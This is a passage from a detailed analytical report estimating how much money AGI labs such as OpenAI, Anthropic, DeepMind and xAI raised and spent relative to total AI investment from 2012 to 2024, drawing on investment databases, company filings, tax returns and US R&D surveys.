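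Generative AI is a looser match for AGI. Quid finds these companies by searching for "generative AI", "gen AI" or "generative artificial intelligence". The search can include a company that sells a writing assistant built on someone else's model and miss an AGI lab that describes itself in other words, so the resulting share could overstate or understate the AGI labs' share. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) warns that identifying companies by keywords and industry tags may misclassify some of them.

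Adding up the investment in any single PitchBook subsegment would miss at least one major lab. Burke describes a subsegment for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and says its companies "commonly have artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a long-term goal". Burke counts 73 companies that were developing competitive language models or competitive approaches to AGI. But in the same document's list of the best-funded companies, OpenAI and Anthropic appear under "AI core", which Burke defines as the building blocks and developer tools for AI. Hernandez puts xAI under "natural language technology".

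The whole horizontal platforms segment contains all three labs, but also many companies with no stated interest in AGI. It raised $66.9 billion in 2024, or 47 per cent of PitchBook's $141.1 billion total. In the last quarter of 2024, when AGI labs raised exceptionally large rounds, the segment raised $34.2 billion. The quarter's largest rounds for OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic made up about 49 per cent of that, and a single round for Databricks, which sells data-management software, made up 29 per cent.

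A few large deals can change any of these shares. According to Kariuki, only 15 of the 3,526 private funding events in 2024 exceeded $1 billion. Leaving out one $6 billion round, or recording it in the wrong year, would change the numerator by 4 per cent of all private investment. Adding up the funding of named labs is therefore a safer way to calculate the numerator than relying on a database's categories. The databases are more useful for the denominator.

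The result changed quickly the following year. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading focus area received $143.2 billion of the $344.7 billion in private investment in 2025. That was 42 per cent of private investment and 25 per cent of all corporate investment. Generative AI received $170.9 billion, almost half of private investment, so at least $27.7 billion of it must have gone to companies in other focus areas or in none. Applying the 2025 shares to 2012–2024 would greatly exaggerate the labs' place in the earlier period.

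### What applied investment bought

CSET's data cover 2015–2019, before the AGI labs' largest funding rounds. According to CSET, most privately held AI companies in those years focused on transportation, business services or general-purpose applications. Any AGI lab in the data would fit best under general-purpose applications, but so would a company that sells ordinary machine-learning tools. The summary findings don't give dollar amounts for these three groups, so they can't be used to calculate AGI labs' share of investment.

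In China, investors concentrated on transportation, security and biometrics (such as facial recognition), and arts and leisure. In the United States and elsewhere, more of the investment went to business uses, general-purpose applications, and medicine and life sciences.

Brookings gives amounts for two smaller areas. From 2015 to 2019, disclosed investment in security and biometrics came to $6.1 billion in the United States, $5.6 billion in China and $1.1 billion in the rest of the world. That area received 13 per cent of all disclosed AI investment in China and 7 per cent in the United States. Companies focused on military, public-safety and government uses raised about $745 million worldwide over the same five years.

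Mutis classifies American AI companies by industry. Of about 1,300 companies with an industry code, 49 per cent were software publishers, 17 per cent designed computer systems for clients, 10 per cent were manufacturers and only 1.3 per cent were healthcare companies. The codes are based on what a company sells rather than who uses it, so a company that sells scan-reading software to hospitals may count as a software publisher. The percentages are shares of companies and don't measure how much money each industry received.

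Medicine looks much larger when measured in dollars. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* lists "Drugs, Cancer, Molecular, Drug Discovery" as the area with the most private AI investment in 2020, at more than $13.8 billion. That was 4.5 times as much as in 2019 and equivalent to a fifth of all the corporate AI investment the report recorded for 2020. As with the hypothetical drug developer, much of the money may have paid for laboratory work.

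In 2024, the clearly applied areas with the most investment in the AI Index were medicine and healthcare ($10.8 billion), autonomous vehicles ($9.4 billion), financial technology ($6.9 billion) and manufacturing ($6.6 billion). Data management and processing received $16.6 billion, but it is not clearly applied because its customers could include AGI labs as well as banks and shops.

Marketing and digital advertising received only $1.6 billion, about 1 per cent of private investment. Yet advertising is among the most profitable uses of machine learning, and Google and Meta pay for their own systems out of revenue. The low figure reflects which companies needed outside funding and doesn't measure total spending on machine learning for adverts.

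PitchBook's segments show funding shifting towards general-purpose technology late in the period. Burke reports that vertical applications raised $42.9 billion in 2023 and horizontal platforms $33 billion. For 2024, Hernandez reports $45.5 billion for vertical applications and $66.9 billion for horizontal platforms. Investors still made more than twice as many deals in vertical applications as in horizontal platforms, 3,673 against 1,550. Applied companies kept most of their funding as the labs' rounds grew. Hernandez calculates that funding for vertical applications fell by 5.3 per cent, while funding for autonomous machines more than doubled.

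Quid's private investment figures also do not account for money from Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds. The 2026 edition of the AI Index cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. For comparison, Quid records $119.3 billion of private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2024. Counting any of the guidance fund money that went to applied companies would lower the AGI share of the world total.

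### Revisions and changed categories

Published totals for a past year often rise later, sometimes by a large amount. Kariuki explains that Quid constantly adds companies to its database, which can raise reported totals for earlier years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) put private investment in 2021 at about $93.5 billion. *The Economy*, the corresponding chapter of the 2023 edition, gave $91.9 billion for 2022. The table compares early figures with later ones.

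| Quantity | Early figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, corporate investment in 2020 | $67.9 billion (2021 edition) | $221.87 billion (2025 edition) | 227% |
| AI Index, private investment in 2021 | $93.5 billion (2022 edition) | $145.4 billion (2025 edition) | 56% |
| AI Index, private investment in 2022 | $91.9 billion (2023 edition) | $113.01 billion (2025 edition) | 23% |
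| PitchBook, venture capital in 2021 | $143 billion (April 2024) | $162.5 billion (February 2025) | 14% |
| AI Index, private investment in 2024 | $150.79 billion (2025 edition) | $151.48 billion (2026 edition) | 0.5% |

Mixing figures from different editions of the AI Index can hide a trend. The 2023 edition reports that private investment fell by 26.7 per cent between 2021 and 2022, but comparing its 2022 figure with the 2021 figure in the previous edition suggests almost no change. The reported fall implies that Quid had raised its 2021 figure by a third within a year, from $93.5 billion to about $125 billion. The 2025 edition puts the fall at 22 per cent.

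Revisions also affect the AGI share. A lab that raised $1 billion in 2020 would have received 1.5 per cent of that year's corporate investment according to the 2021 edition, but less than 0.5 per cent according to the 2025 edition. The labs' funding rounds are few and well known, so rounds added to a database later are more likely to be other companies'. AGI shares calculated soon after a year ends will therefore tend to be too high.

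PitchBook may have revised some of its figures because it broadened its definition of an AI company. Hernandez's list of the best-funded AI companies at the end of 2024 includes the payments company Stripe, which had raised $8.7 billion, and the video-game developer Epic Games, which had raised $7.7 billion. Neither appears in Burke's list from a year earlier, although the tenth company on that list had raised less than $1.6 billion. Unless both companies raised nearly all their money in 2024, PitchBook must have reclassified them. Both use machine learning, but counting all their funding as AI investment uses the term very loosely.

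The AI Index has also changed its categories. Its leading focus area was called "AI infrastructure/research/governance" in the 2025 edition and "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance" in the 2026 edition. The 2026 edition added areas such as AI agents, defence and legal technology, and dropped others, including manufacturing, semantic search, and language processing and customer support. Relabelling may therefore explain part of the rise in the leading area's share from 25 to 42 per cent, although the area's funding grew too much for relabelling to be the main cause. Stanford HAI cautions that the area combines several priorities and is not a precise measure of any one of them.

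Stanford HAI may also have revised its generative AI figure for 2024. According to the 2026 edition, this funding grew by "over 200%" to $170.9 billion in 2025. Growth from the $33.9 billion given in the 2025 edition would be about 400 per cent, which is unlikely to be described as "over 200%". If growth was between 200 and 300 per cent, the revised 2024 figure would be between $43 billion and $57 billion, and generative AI's share of that year's private investment would be 28 to 38 per cent instead of 22.5. This is only an inference from one phrase, because Stanford HAI does not state a revised figure.

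### When each series begins

The AI Index's investment series begins in 2013. Its breakdown by focus area begins only in 2018 and its generative AI series in 2019, so neither can be used to calculate a share for the whole of 2012–2024.

The CSET data that Our World in Data published in July 2024 covered 2013–2023, but the 2026 version begins in 2016. Our World in Data also converts the amounts into constant 2021 dollars. Anyone who uses the older version to fill in 2013–2015 is therefore combining two versions of the data, and should not add these figures to the AI Index's totals.

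PitchBook's charts go back to 2012, but Burke gives numbers only from 2018 and Hernandez only from 2020. The best place to look for a 2012 figure is the OECD's study of venture capital in AI companies from 2012 to 2020. That study excludes acquisitions, so its figure would not be comparable with the AI Index's corporate series.

Adding the missing year, 2012, would raise the $1.62 trillion total by at most $14.57 billion, or less than 1 per cent, if corporate investment that year was no higher than in 2013. The gap matters more for the history of the labs, because DeepMind was still independent in 2012.

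## What the AGI labs raised and spent

The records of what each AGI lab raised and spent vary in quality. DeepMind files company accounts in the United Kingdom. OpenAI began as a charity and files public tax returns. Anthropic disclosed several years of finances when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. For xAI and Safe Superintelligence, the most accessible figures come from the funding rounds they announced.

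### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind Technologies Limited remained a separate legal company after Google bought it, so it had to file annual accounts with Companies House, the UK company registry. Google Brain and Facebook's FAIR were never separate companies, so they have no equivalent record. DeepMind's staff costs were about £105 million in 2016. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* puts staff and related costs at £398 million in 2018 and £468 million in 2019.

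DeepMind's reported losses are a poor guide to its spending, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, was both its owner and its main source of income. Each year's turnover plus that year's loss, or minus that year's profit, gives a rough estimate of total costs.

| Year | Turnover | Result | Implied total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £103 million | Loss of £470 million | £573 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | Loss of £477 million | £743 million |
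| 2020 | £826 million | Profit of £44 million | £782 million |

The estimate for 2019 is slightly too high. City AM's *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time* gives the same loss for that year, but its earlier article *Google AI unit reports huge losses* puts administrative expenses at £717 million, about £26 million below the estimate. Interest and similar items probably explain the difference.

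Between 2019 and 2020 DeepMind's costs rose by about 5 per cent while its turnover tripled, giving it its first profit. DeepMind sold little to the public. It worked for other parts of Alphabet at prices agreed within the group, for example on cutting electricity use in Google's data centres and on a more natural voice for Google's assistant. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* notes that DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump and mentions a suggestion of "creative" accounting. Measuring DeepMind's spending by its losses would give £477 million for 2019 and nothing for 2020, even though its costs rose.

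Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019, according to City AM. A parent company's loans typically cover its subsidiary's earlier losses, so adding the write-off to DeepMind's yearly costs would probably count the same spending twice.

Computing costs are harder to correct for. Subtracting staff costs from the £717 million leaves about £250 million in 2019 for technical infrastructure and everything else. DeepMind trained its systems on Google's machines, so this figure depends on what Google charged. If Google charged only its own costs, the accounts leave out the profit margin an independent lab would have paid a cloud company. If Google charged less than its costs, the accounts also leave out the part it absorbed. Tax rules limit the distortion by requiring companies in the same group to charge each other roughly market prices, but a market price is hard to establish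 for computing on that scale. The accounts are therefore more likely to understate DeepMind's spending than to overstate it.

After 2023, DeepMind's accounts also leave out part of the merged lab, Google DeepMind. The *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 covers only the British company, while the merged lab includes Google Brain, whose researchers mostly worked for Google itself.

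### OpenAI's pledges and tax filings

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its backers said they had committed $1 billion. US charities must file a yearly return called Form 990, which makes it possible to check how much arrived. Civic Intelligence, a website that compiles these returns, gives the following figures for OpenAI's non-profit.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
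| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 31.9 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| 2021 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

The charity's revenue over the six years was $132 million, about 13 per cent of the pledge. Donors may have given less than that, since some of the revenue could have been interest or other income. A database that recorded $1 billion for OpenAI in 2015 would have overstated the charity's income more than sevenfold and assigned all of it to a year when the lab had barely started work.

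A donor pledged $20 million to OpenAI in 2017, but OpenAI did not receive it until 2018, according to its *Schedule O*, an attachment to one of the returns. That sum equals 60 per cent of the revenue recorded for 2017, so the yearly figures are less reliable than the six-year total.

At the end of 2018, the lab's net assets were $2.2 million, equal to about two weeks of that year's expenses.

OpenAI's spending appears to collapse in 2019 because most of its staff and expenses moved to a for-profit subsidiary, set up that March, that could take money from investors. The tax return, Form 990, covered only the charity. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists expenses of $7.78 million for the charity in 2024, a year in which the subsidiary spent billions. The tax returns are therefore good evidence of OpenAI's spending from 2016 to 2018, but almost no evidence of it after that.

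### Funding rounds and their terms

The table lists the main funding events up to the end of 2024. The amounts are the headline figures that the companies announced or the press reported. The last column separates cash from cloud credits, which let a company use a provider's computers without paying, and staged commitments, which the investor pays in instalments.

| Date | Lab and funder | Headline amount | Form of the money |
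|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | DeepMind: venture funds and individuals | More than $50 million (reported) | Cash for shares |
| January 2014 | DeepMind: sale to Google | About £400 million | Payment to existing shareholders |
| December 2015 | OpenAI: founding donors | $1 billion | Pledges; $132 million of revenue by 2021 |
| July 2019 | OpenAI: Microsoft | $1 billion | Staged |
| 2021 | OpenAI: Microsoft | About $2 billion (reported) | Staged |
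| January 2023 | OpenAI: Microsoft | About $10 billion (reported) | Staged; reportedly much of it cloud credits |
| October 2024 | OpenAI: several investors | $6.6 billion | Cash, convertible into shares |
| May 2021 | Anthropic: first round | $124 million | Cash for shares |
| April 2022 | Anthropic: second round | $580 million | Cash for shares |
| May 2023 | Anthropic: third round | $450 million | Cash for shares |
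| 2023 | Anthropic: Google | Up to $2.55 billion | Partly staged |
| September 2023 | Anthropic: Amazon | Up to $4 billion | Staged convertible notes |
| February 2024 | Anthropic: Menlo Ventures | $750 million | Cash for shares |
| November 2024 | Anthropic: Amazon | $4 billion | Staged convertible notes |
| 2022 and June 2023 | Inflection: Microsoft and others | $225 million and $1.3 billion | Second round partly cloud credits |
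| May and December 2024 | xAI: two rounds | $6 billion each | Cash for shares |
| September 2024 | Safe Superintelligence: venture funds | $1 billion | Cash for shares |

Safe Superintelligence belongs in the narrow count because its sole stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started Inflection in 2022. It trained its own general-purpose models but described its goal as a personal assistant, so it belongs only in the wide count.

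Google's purchase of DeepMind should not count as spending on AGI research, because the £400 million went to existing shareholders.

The FTC's total of $13.75 billion for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears to include about $750 million from OpenAI's October 2024 round, so adding it to the full $6.6 billion raised in that round would count the $750 million twice. Microsoft made some of its investment in cloud credits, which OpenAI could use only for computing. The credits still represent real resources, but their value depends on the price Microsoft set, and they cost Microsoft less than their face value if that price included a profit.

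Amazon invested its $8 billion in Anthropic in stages, through convertible notes from 2023 to 2025, according to the Amazon quarterly report cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some of the money announced in 2024 therefore arrived in 2025, after the period covered here. Galileo Research (2026) lists $2.75 billion of the first $4 billion under December 2023, but Amazon announced that payment in March 2024. The choice of year changes Anthropic's share of 2024 private investment by 1.8 percentage points.

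The labs in the narrow count had raised about $45 billion at headline value by the end of 2024. That total uses OpenAI's actual non-profit revenue instead of the 2015 pledges and excludes the sale of DeepMind. Announcements in 2023 and 2024 account for about nine tenths of it.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which US companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Such filings include accounts for several past years, so this is one of the few sources on an independent AGI lab's costs before 2025.

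The net loss is the least useful figure for measuring spending, though it attracts the most attention. Anthropic took much of its funding as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares that noteholders could claim become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, including $72.4 billion from this charge. The operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $693 million.

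The same problem affects 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a net loss of about $8.3 billion for that year, while *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives an operating loss of $2.98 billion, based on Reuters' account of a draft of the filing. The same kind of charge probably accounts for most of the $5.3 billion difference.

Operating expenses equal revenue plus the operating loss. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives revenue of $386 million for 2024, which implies expenses of about $3.4 billion. ChatGPT wrote that summary of the filing, so the revenue figure may be wrong. However, adding the summary's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion to that year's operating loss of $8.06 billion gives $12.65 billion, which matches the expenses that Dina reports.

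Anthropic and OpenAI record expenses differently. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic's expenses therefore look larger for the same business. The difference was small in 2024, when the cloud companies' cuts could only be a fraction of $386 million, but it grows with sales.

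### The labs' computing bills

Computing was the largest cost at both labs. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023. Dina reports $7.33 billion for 2025, three times the 2024 figure, so Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in 2024, more than 70 per cent of its operating expenses. This is consistent with Lee's figure of $1.35 billion for Amazon's cloud alone, since Anthropic also rented computers from Google.

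Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. OpenAI owned few chips that year, so its payments for computing cover nearly all the computing it used.

Those three amounts add up to $5.8 billion, but the actual cost was probably higher. OpenAI amortised the research computing, spreading its cost over several years and recording only part of it in 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that all R&D computing in 2024 cost about $5 billion. Adding inference brings the total to about $6.8 billion.

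| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.4 billion, including data | About $0.1 billion (extrapolated) |
| 2023 | $1.2–2.3 billion (extrapolated) | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | About $6.8 billion | About $2.4 billion |

OpenAI's figure for 2022 comes from financial documents that Fortune described in January 2023. The extrapolations use Epoch's estimate that spending on computing grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Tripling OpenAI's 2022 figure gives the lower end of the range for 2023, and dividing its 2024 figure by three gives the upper end. Epoch's growth rates cover a longer and later period, so the extrapolated figures show only the likely scale.

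Inference, such as answering ChatGPT users' questions, is a commercial service, and an analyst could reasonably exclude it from AGI spending. On Epoch's figures, that would remove about a quarter of OpenAI's computing bill in 2024. But the inference figure is uncertain. Willison (2024) quotes a July 2024 estimate of $4 billion, more than twice Epoch's figure. That estimate relied on one person with knowledge of the servers that OpenAI rented from Microsoft, who said that more than 80 per cent of the cluster was running ChatGPT.

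Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for released models, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of spending on R&D computing. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and other research. Estimating a lab's budget from the published training costs of its models would therefore miss most of it. Epoch has published a split between research and other computing for Anthropic in 2025, but applying it to 2024 would be risky because the company's revenue grew twelvefold between the two years.

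### Three worked years

The years 2016, 2019 and 2024 show how the labs' share changed and how much the money raised can differ from the money spent. The denominator for the share is the AI Index's total private investment, which excludes donations and Google's funding of DeepMind.

In 2016, OpenAI was the only lab in the narrow count. Its donors received no shares, so the labs' share of private investment was strictly zero. If OpenAI's $13.8 million of revenue is counted anyway, its share was about 0.09 per cent of an estimated $16 billion. The AI Index's published chart labels only total corporate investment, $33.8 billion, so the estimate assumes that private investment made up about 48 per cent of that total, as it did in 2017.

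OpenAI spent $11.2 million that year, close to what it raised. DeepMind spent about $140 million on staff alone, so spending was at least 13 times as high under the middle count as under the narrow one.

Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2019, equal to 1.7 per cent of that year's $58.2 billion in private investment. OpenAI spent only a small part of it that year. The charity's tax return no longer covers the whole lab, but if spending stayed at the 2018 level of $51.5 million, the commitment was almost 20 times what OpenAI spent in 2019. If spending doubled, the commitment was still almost ten times as large.

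DeepMind's expenses of £717 million were about $0.9 billion at that year's average exchange rate, which brings estimated spending in the middle count to roughly $1 billion. The narrow count's fundraising total is about the same, but this is a coincidence, since nearly all the spending was DeepMind's and all the fundraising was OpenAI's.

**2024.** Four labs in the narrow count announced or received large sums.

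| Lab | Money raised in 2024 | Included |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | $12 billion | Two rounds |
| Anthropic | $7.5 billion | Amazon's $2.75 billion and $4 billion; Menlo's $750 million |
| OpenAI | $6.6 billion | October round |
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion | September round |
| Total | $27.1 billion | |

The total is 18 per cent of the year's $150.8 billion in private investment. Leaving out Amazon's second $4 billion, which it paid in stages, lowers the share to 15 per cent. Counting any instalments that Microsoft and Google paid in 2024 on earlier commitments would raise the share. Both percentages are below the 25 per cent that went to the AI Index's broader "AI infrastructure/research/governance" category.

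Spending figures are available for two of the four labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Press reports in autumn 2024 put OpenAI's expected revenue at $3.7 billion and its expected loss at about $5 billion, which implies costs of about $8.7 billion. Adding Anthropic's costs of $3.4 billion brings the total to about $12.1 billion, compared with the $14.1 billion the two labs raised. Revenue from customers covered about $4.1 billion of the spending, and investors had to cover the remaining $8 billion or so. Expenses would be a poor measure of xAI's spending because it bought many of its own chips, which count as capital expenditure.

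| Year | Money raised, narrow count | Share of private investment | Money spent by the same labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million, all non-profit revenue | 0.09% if included | $11.2 million |
| 2019 | $1 billion | 1.7% | Perhaps $50–100 million |
| 2024 | $27.1 billion | 18% | $12.1 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |

The gap between raising and spending can grow much larger when a lab has paying customers and eager investors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by mid-2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still held $131 billion.

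## AI research and capital spending inside large technology companies

Investment databases leave out what Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon spend internally on AI. The companies' annual reports include this spending but do not separate it from other spending on research and equipment.

### What the accounts report

Listed US companies publish their R&D expense and their purchases of property and equipment. They rarely say how much of either went to AI, and none reports AGI spending separately. Alphabet's R&D expense of $49.3 billion in 2024 covers phones, maps and quantum computers as well as language models. Meta's $43.9 billion includes its virtual-reality headsets. Amazon's nearest equivalent is "technology and infrastructure", at $88.5 billion, which also includes the cost of running its data centres.

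Alphabet comes closest to reporting what it spends on general models. Since 2023 it has reported some shared AI research, including the development of general-purpose models, under "Alphabet-level activities" rather than in the results for its individual businesses. These activities made an operating loss of $9.2 billion in 2023. The loss also includes head-office costs, redundancy payments and the cost of giving up office space, so it is better read as a rough upper limit on spending on the shared research than as an estimate of it. DeepMind's British accounts are more specific, but they cover only one part of the merged laboratory.

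Rented computers also enter R&D expense differently from purchased ones. If OpenAI rents $6 billion of computing for research, the full amount is an expense in the year it uses the machines. If Google buys $6 billion of chips for research and depreciates them over six years, only $1 billion a year enters its R&D expense. When spending on chips is rising quickly, comparing R&D expenses therefore overstates the AGI labs' spending relative to that of companies that buy their chips.

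### McKinsey's estimate for 2016

*Artificial Intelligence: The Next Digital Frontier?* (2017), a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated that technology giants spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. About 90 per cent of that went on research, development and deployment, and the rest on buying AI companies. Start-ups attracted another $6 billion to $9 billion from venture capital, private equity and other outside sources. On these figures, the giants accounted for about 77 per cent of all AI investment.

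McKinsey started with 35 technology and advanced-manufacturing companies that were investing in AI. It calculated AI spending as a share of revenue for some of them and used that ratio to estimate spending at the rest. If the measured companies spent 2 per cent of revenue on AI, for example, McKinsey would count $1 billion for another company with revenue of $50 billion. The companies that disclosed enough to be measured were probably also the keenest on AI, in which case the estimate is too high.

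The companies' accounts give some reason to think McKinsey's estimate was too high. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft together reported about $58 billion of R&D and similar expenses for 2016, covering everything from phones to office software. McKinsey's estimate of internal AI spending, which excludes acquisitions, is $18 billion to $27 billion, or 31 to 47 per cent of that total. The comparison is loose, because McKinsey included more companies and deployment can include costs outside R&D. Still, a third of the five companies' R&D would be a large share for AI in 2016.

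### The official US survey

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, surveys business research every year with the Census Bureau. The survey covers companies with at least ten employees in the United States and asks how much of their domestic R&D concerned AI. NCSES tables put AI research at $20.6 billion in 2020 and $28.9 billion in 2021. The 2022 table, *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, gives $37.0 billion. For 2023, *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* gives $62.4 billion that companies funded themselves and $2.4 billion that others funded.

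| Year | AI R&D in the US ($ billion) | All business R&D in the US ($ billion) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20.6 | 537.6 | 3.8% |
| 2021 | 28.9 | 602.5 | 4.8% |
| 2022 | 37.0 | 691.5 | 5.4% |
| 2023 | 64.8 | 721.8 | 9.0% |

These totals are hard to reconcile with McKinsey's. The survey found about as much AI research in all American businesses in 2020 as McKinsey attributed to 35 companies in 2016. The survey's figure grew by about 34 per cent a year between 2020 and 2022. Projecting that rate back to 2016 gives roughly $6 billion, a quarter to a third of McKinsey's figure for internal spending. The gap is partly due to McKinsey including foreign companies and the cost of putting AI into use. The projection is also crude. Estimates of internal spending in 2016 therefore range from about $6 billion to $27 billion.

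The survey's weakness is that many companies don't answer the AI question. Statisticians fill the gaps by imputing missing answers, which means estimating them from other information, or by reweighting the sample so that companies that replied also represent those that didn't. NCSES marks any figure if more than half of its value comes from these two methods, and it marks the AI total in all four years. It doesn't mark the 2023 figure for biotechnology research, which is nearly twice as large. Companies apparently find it harder to identify their AI research than their biotechnology research.

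The 75 per cent jump in 2023 therefore calls for some caution. It followed the release of ChatGPT, and companies probably spent much more. They may also have become more willing to describe existing work as AI, which would exaggerate the increase. But according to NCSES, some companies reviewed their answers that year and removed spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, which lowered the national total and made 2023 less comparable with earlier years.

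In 2022, about 90 companies with 10,000 or more US employees accounted for $24.7 billion of AI R&D, two thirds of the total. Some 3,200 companies with fewer than 250 employees made up about four fifths of the companies doing AI research but accounted for 9 per cent of the spending. Investment databases are useful for finding these small companies, but they omit most of the large companies' spending.

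Much of this work happened outside internet companies. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components spent $5.1 billion on AI research in 2022, data-processing and hosting companies $4.1 billion, and software publishers $3.8 billion. Aerospace companies spent $1.2 billion, vehicle makers about $770 million and drug companies $218 million. By comparison, the AI Index recorded $13.8 billion of private investment in drug discovery in 2020. The two drug figures cover different years and countries, but the gap also suggests that much of that investment did not pay for AI.

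The part of the information sector that includes search engines and social networks reported the most AI R&D, at $7.7 billion. Its companies did $78.9 billion of R&D in all, so they classed less than a tenth of it as AI. That looks low for businesses that use machine learning to choose what almost every user sees. They may well report work on advert ranking as software, a separate category for which the companies surveyed reported $286 billion of their own R&D in 2023.

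The survey does not identify AGI research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's American research falls within its scope, but the answers are confidential. The AI figures exclude research that US companies carry out abroad, so they omit DeepMind's work in London even though DeepMind's owner is American. An analyst who divides the middle count's spending by the survey total would need to remove DeepMind's London costs from the numerator or add foreign AI research to the denominator.

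### What papers, patents and hiring can show

CSET took a different approach with its Private-Sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (PARAT), which measures what companies produce and whom they employ. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET project that ran the tracker until May 2026, explains the method in its *Documentation*.

PARAT searches more than 280 million scholarly articles, uses machine-learning models to pick out those about AI, and assigns each to the companies its authors name as employers. A paper by researchers at several companies, such as Microsoft and Pfizer, counts in full for each. PARAT identifies AI patents using keywords and the codes that patent offices assign, and it groups documents about the same invention in different countries into one. It also counts the AI workers known to be at each company, but ETO warns that these data are incomplete and advises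 extreme caution outside the United States.

Counts of AI papers and patents are a poor guide to spending. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* listed 691 companies in December 2024, with Alphabet first for AI papers at 11,213, Microsoft second at 10,706 and IBM third at 7,978. IBM had more than twice as many AI patents as Alphabet, 9,135 against 4,387, but its total R&D expense in 2024, about $7.5 billion, was less than a sixth of Alphabet's. The counts partly reflect company habits, since IBM has a long tradition of patenting and Google publishes a great deal.

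The workforce figures can be used to estimate a company's AI payroll, but not its total AI spending. For example, a company with 5,000 AI workers who each cost $400,000 a year would spend $2 billion on payroll. That estimate leaves out chips, which were the largest cost at OpenAI and Anthropic.

PARAT can't separate AGI research from applied work either. It sorts patents by use, such as banking, transport or life sciences, but has no category for AGI. It also normally adds a subsidiary's papers to its parent's, so DeepMind's papers count as Alphabet's. The selection of companies favours established firms. When the tracker covered 1,311 companies, CSET classified 698 as mature and only 55 as start-ups, and explained that large companies have more papers and patents to find. PARAT is most useful here for confirming that AI research was widespread among companies with no AGI mission, but it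 doesn't show what any of them spent on it.

### Capital spending from 2012 to 2024

Capital spending is easier to find than AI research spending, because companies report it every quarter. The table gives purchases of property and equipment from the annual reports of the four largest hyperscalers. Microsoft's fiscal years end in June. The figures exclude equipment acquired through finance leases. They are rounded to the nearest billion dollars, so the totals may differ slightly from the sum of each row.

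| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2013 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2014 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| 2015 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 2016 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 31 |
| 2017 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 40 |
| 2018 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 64 |
| 2019 | 24 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 69 |
| 2020 | 22 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 93 |
| 2021 | 25 | 61 | 19 | 21 | 125 |
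| 2022 | 31 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 150 |
| 2023 | 32 | 53 | 27 | 28 | 140 |
| 2024 | 53 | 83 | 37 | 44 | 217 |

The four companies' capital spending over the thirteen years adds up to about $1 trillion, half of it from 2022 onwards. Including Oracle would add roughly $34 billion. Most of this money was not spent on AI, and counting it all as AI spending would make the AGI labs look negligible. Amazon's capex more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, largely because it built warehouses and delivery capacity for pandemic shopping. Alphabet's 2018 figure includes $2.4 billion for a single building in Manhattan, Chelsea Market. All four companies also bought ordinary servers to store photographs, stream video and run other companies' software.

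Chip sales offer a way to estimate the AI portion of capital spending. Nvidia sold most of the specialised processors used for AI in these years, and it reports data-centre revenue separately. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 closely matches calendar 2024.

| Year | Nvidia's data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Capex of the four hyperscalers ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
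| 2016 | 0.8 | 31 | 3% |
| 2019 | 3.0 | 69 | 4% |
| 2022 | 15.0 | 150 | 10% |
| 2023 | 47.5 | 140 | 34% |
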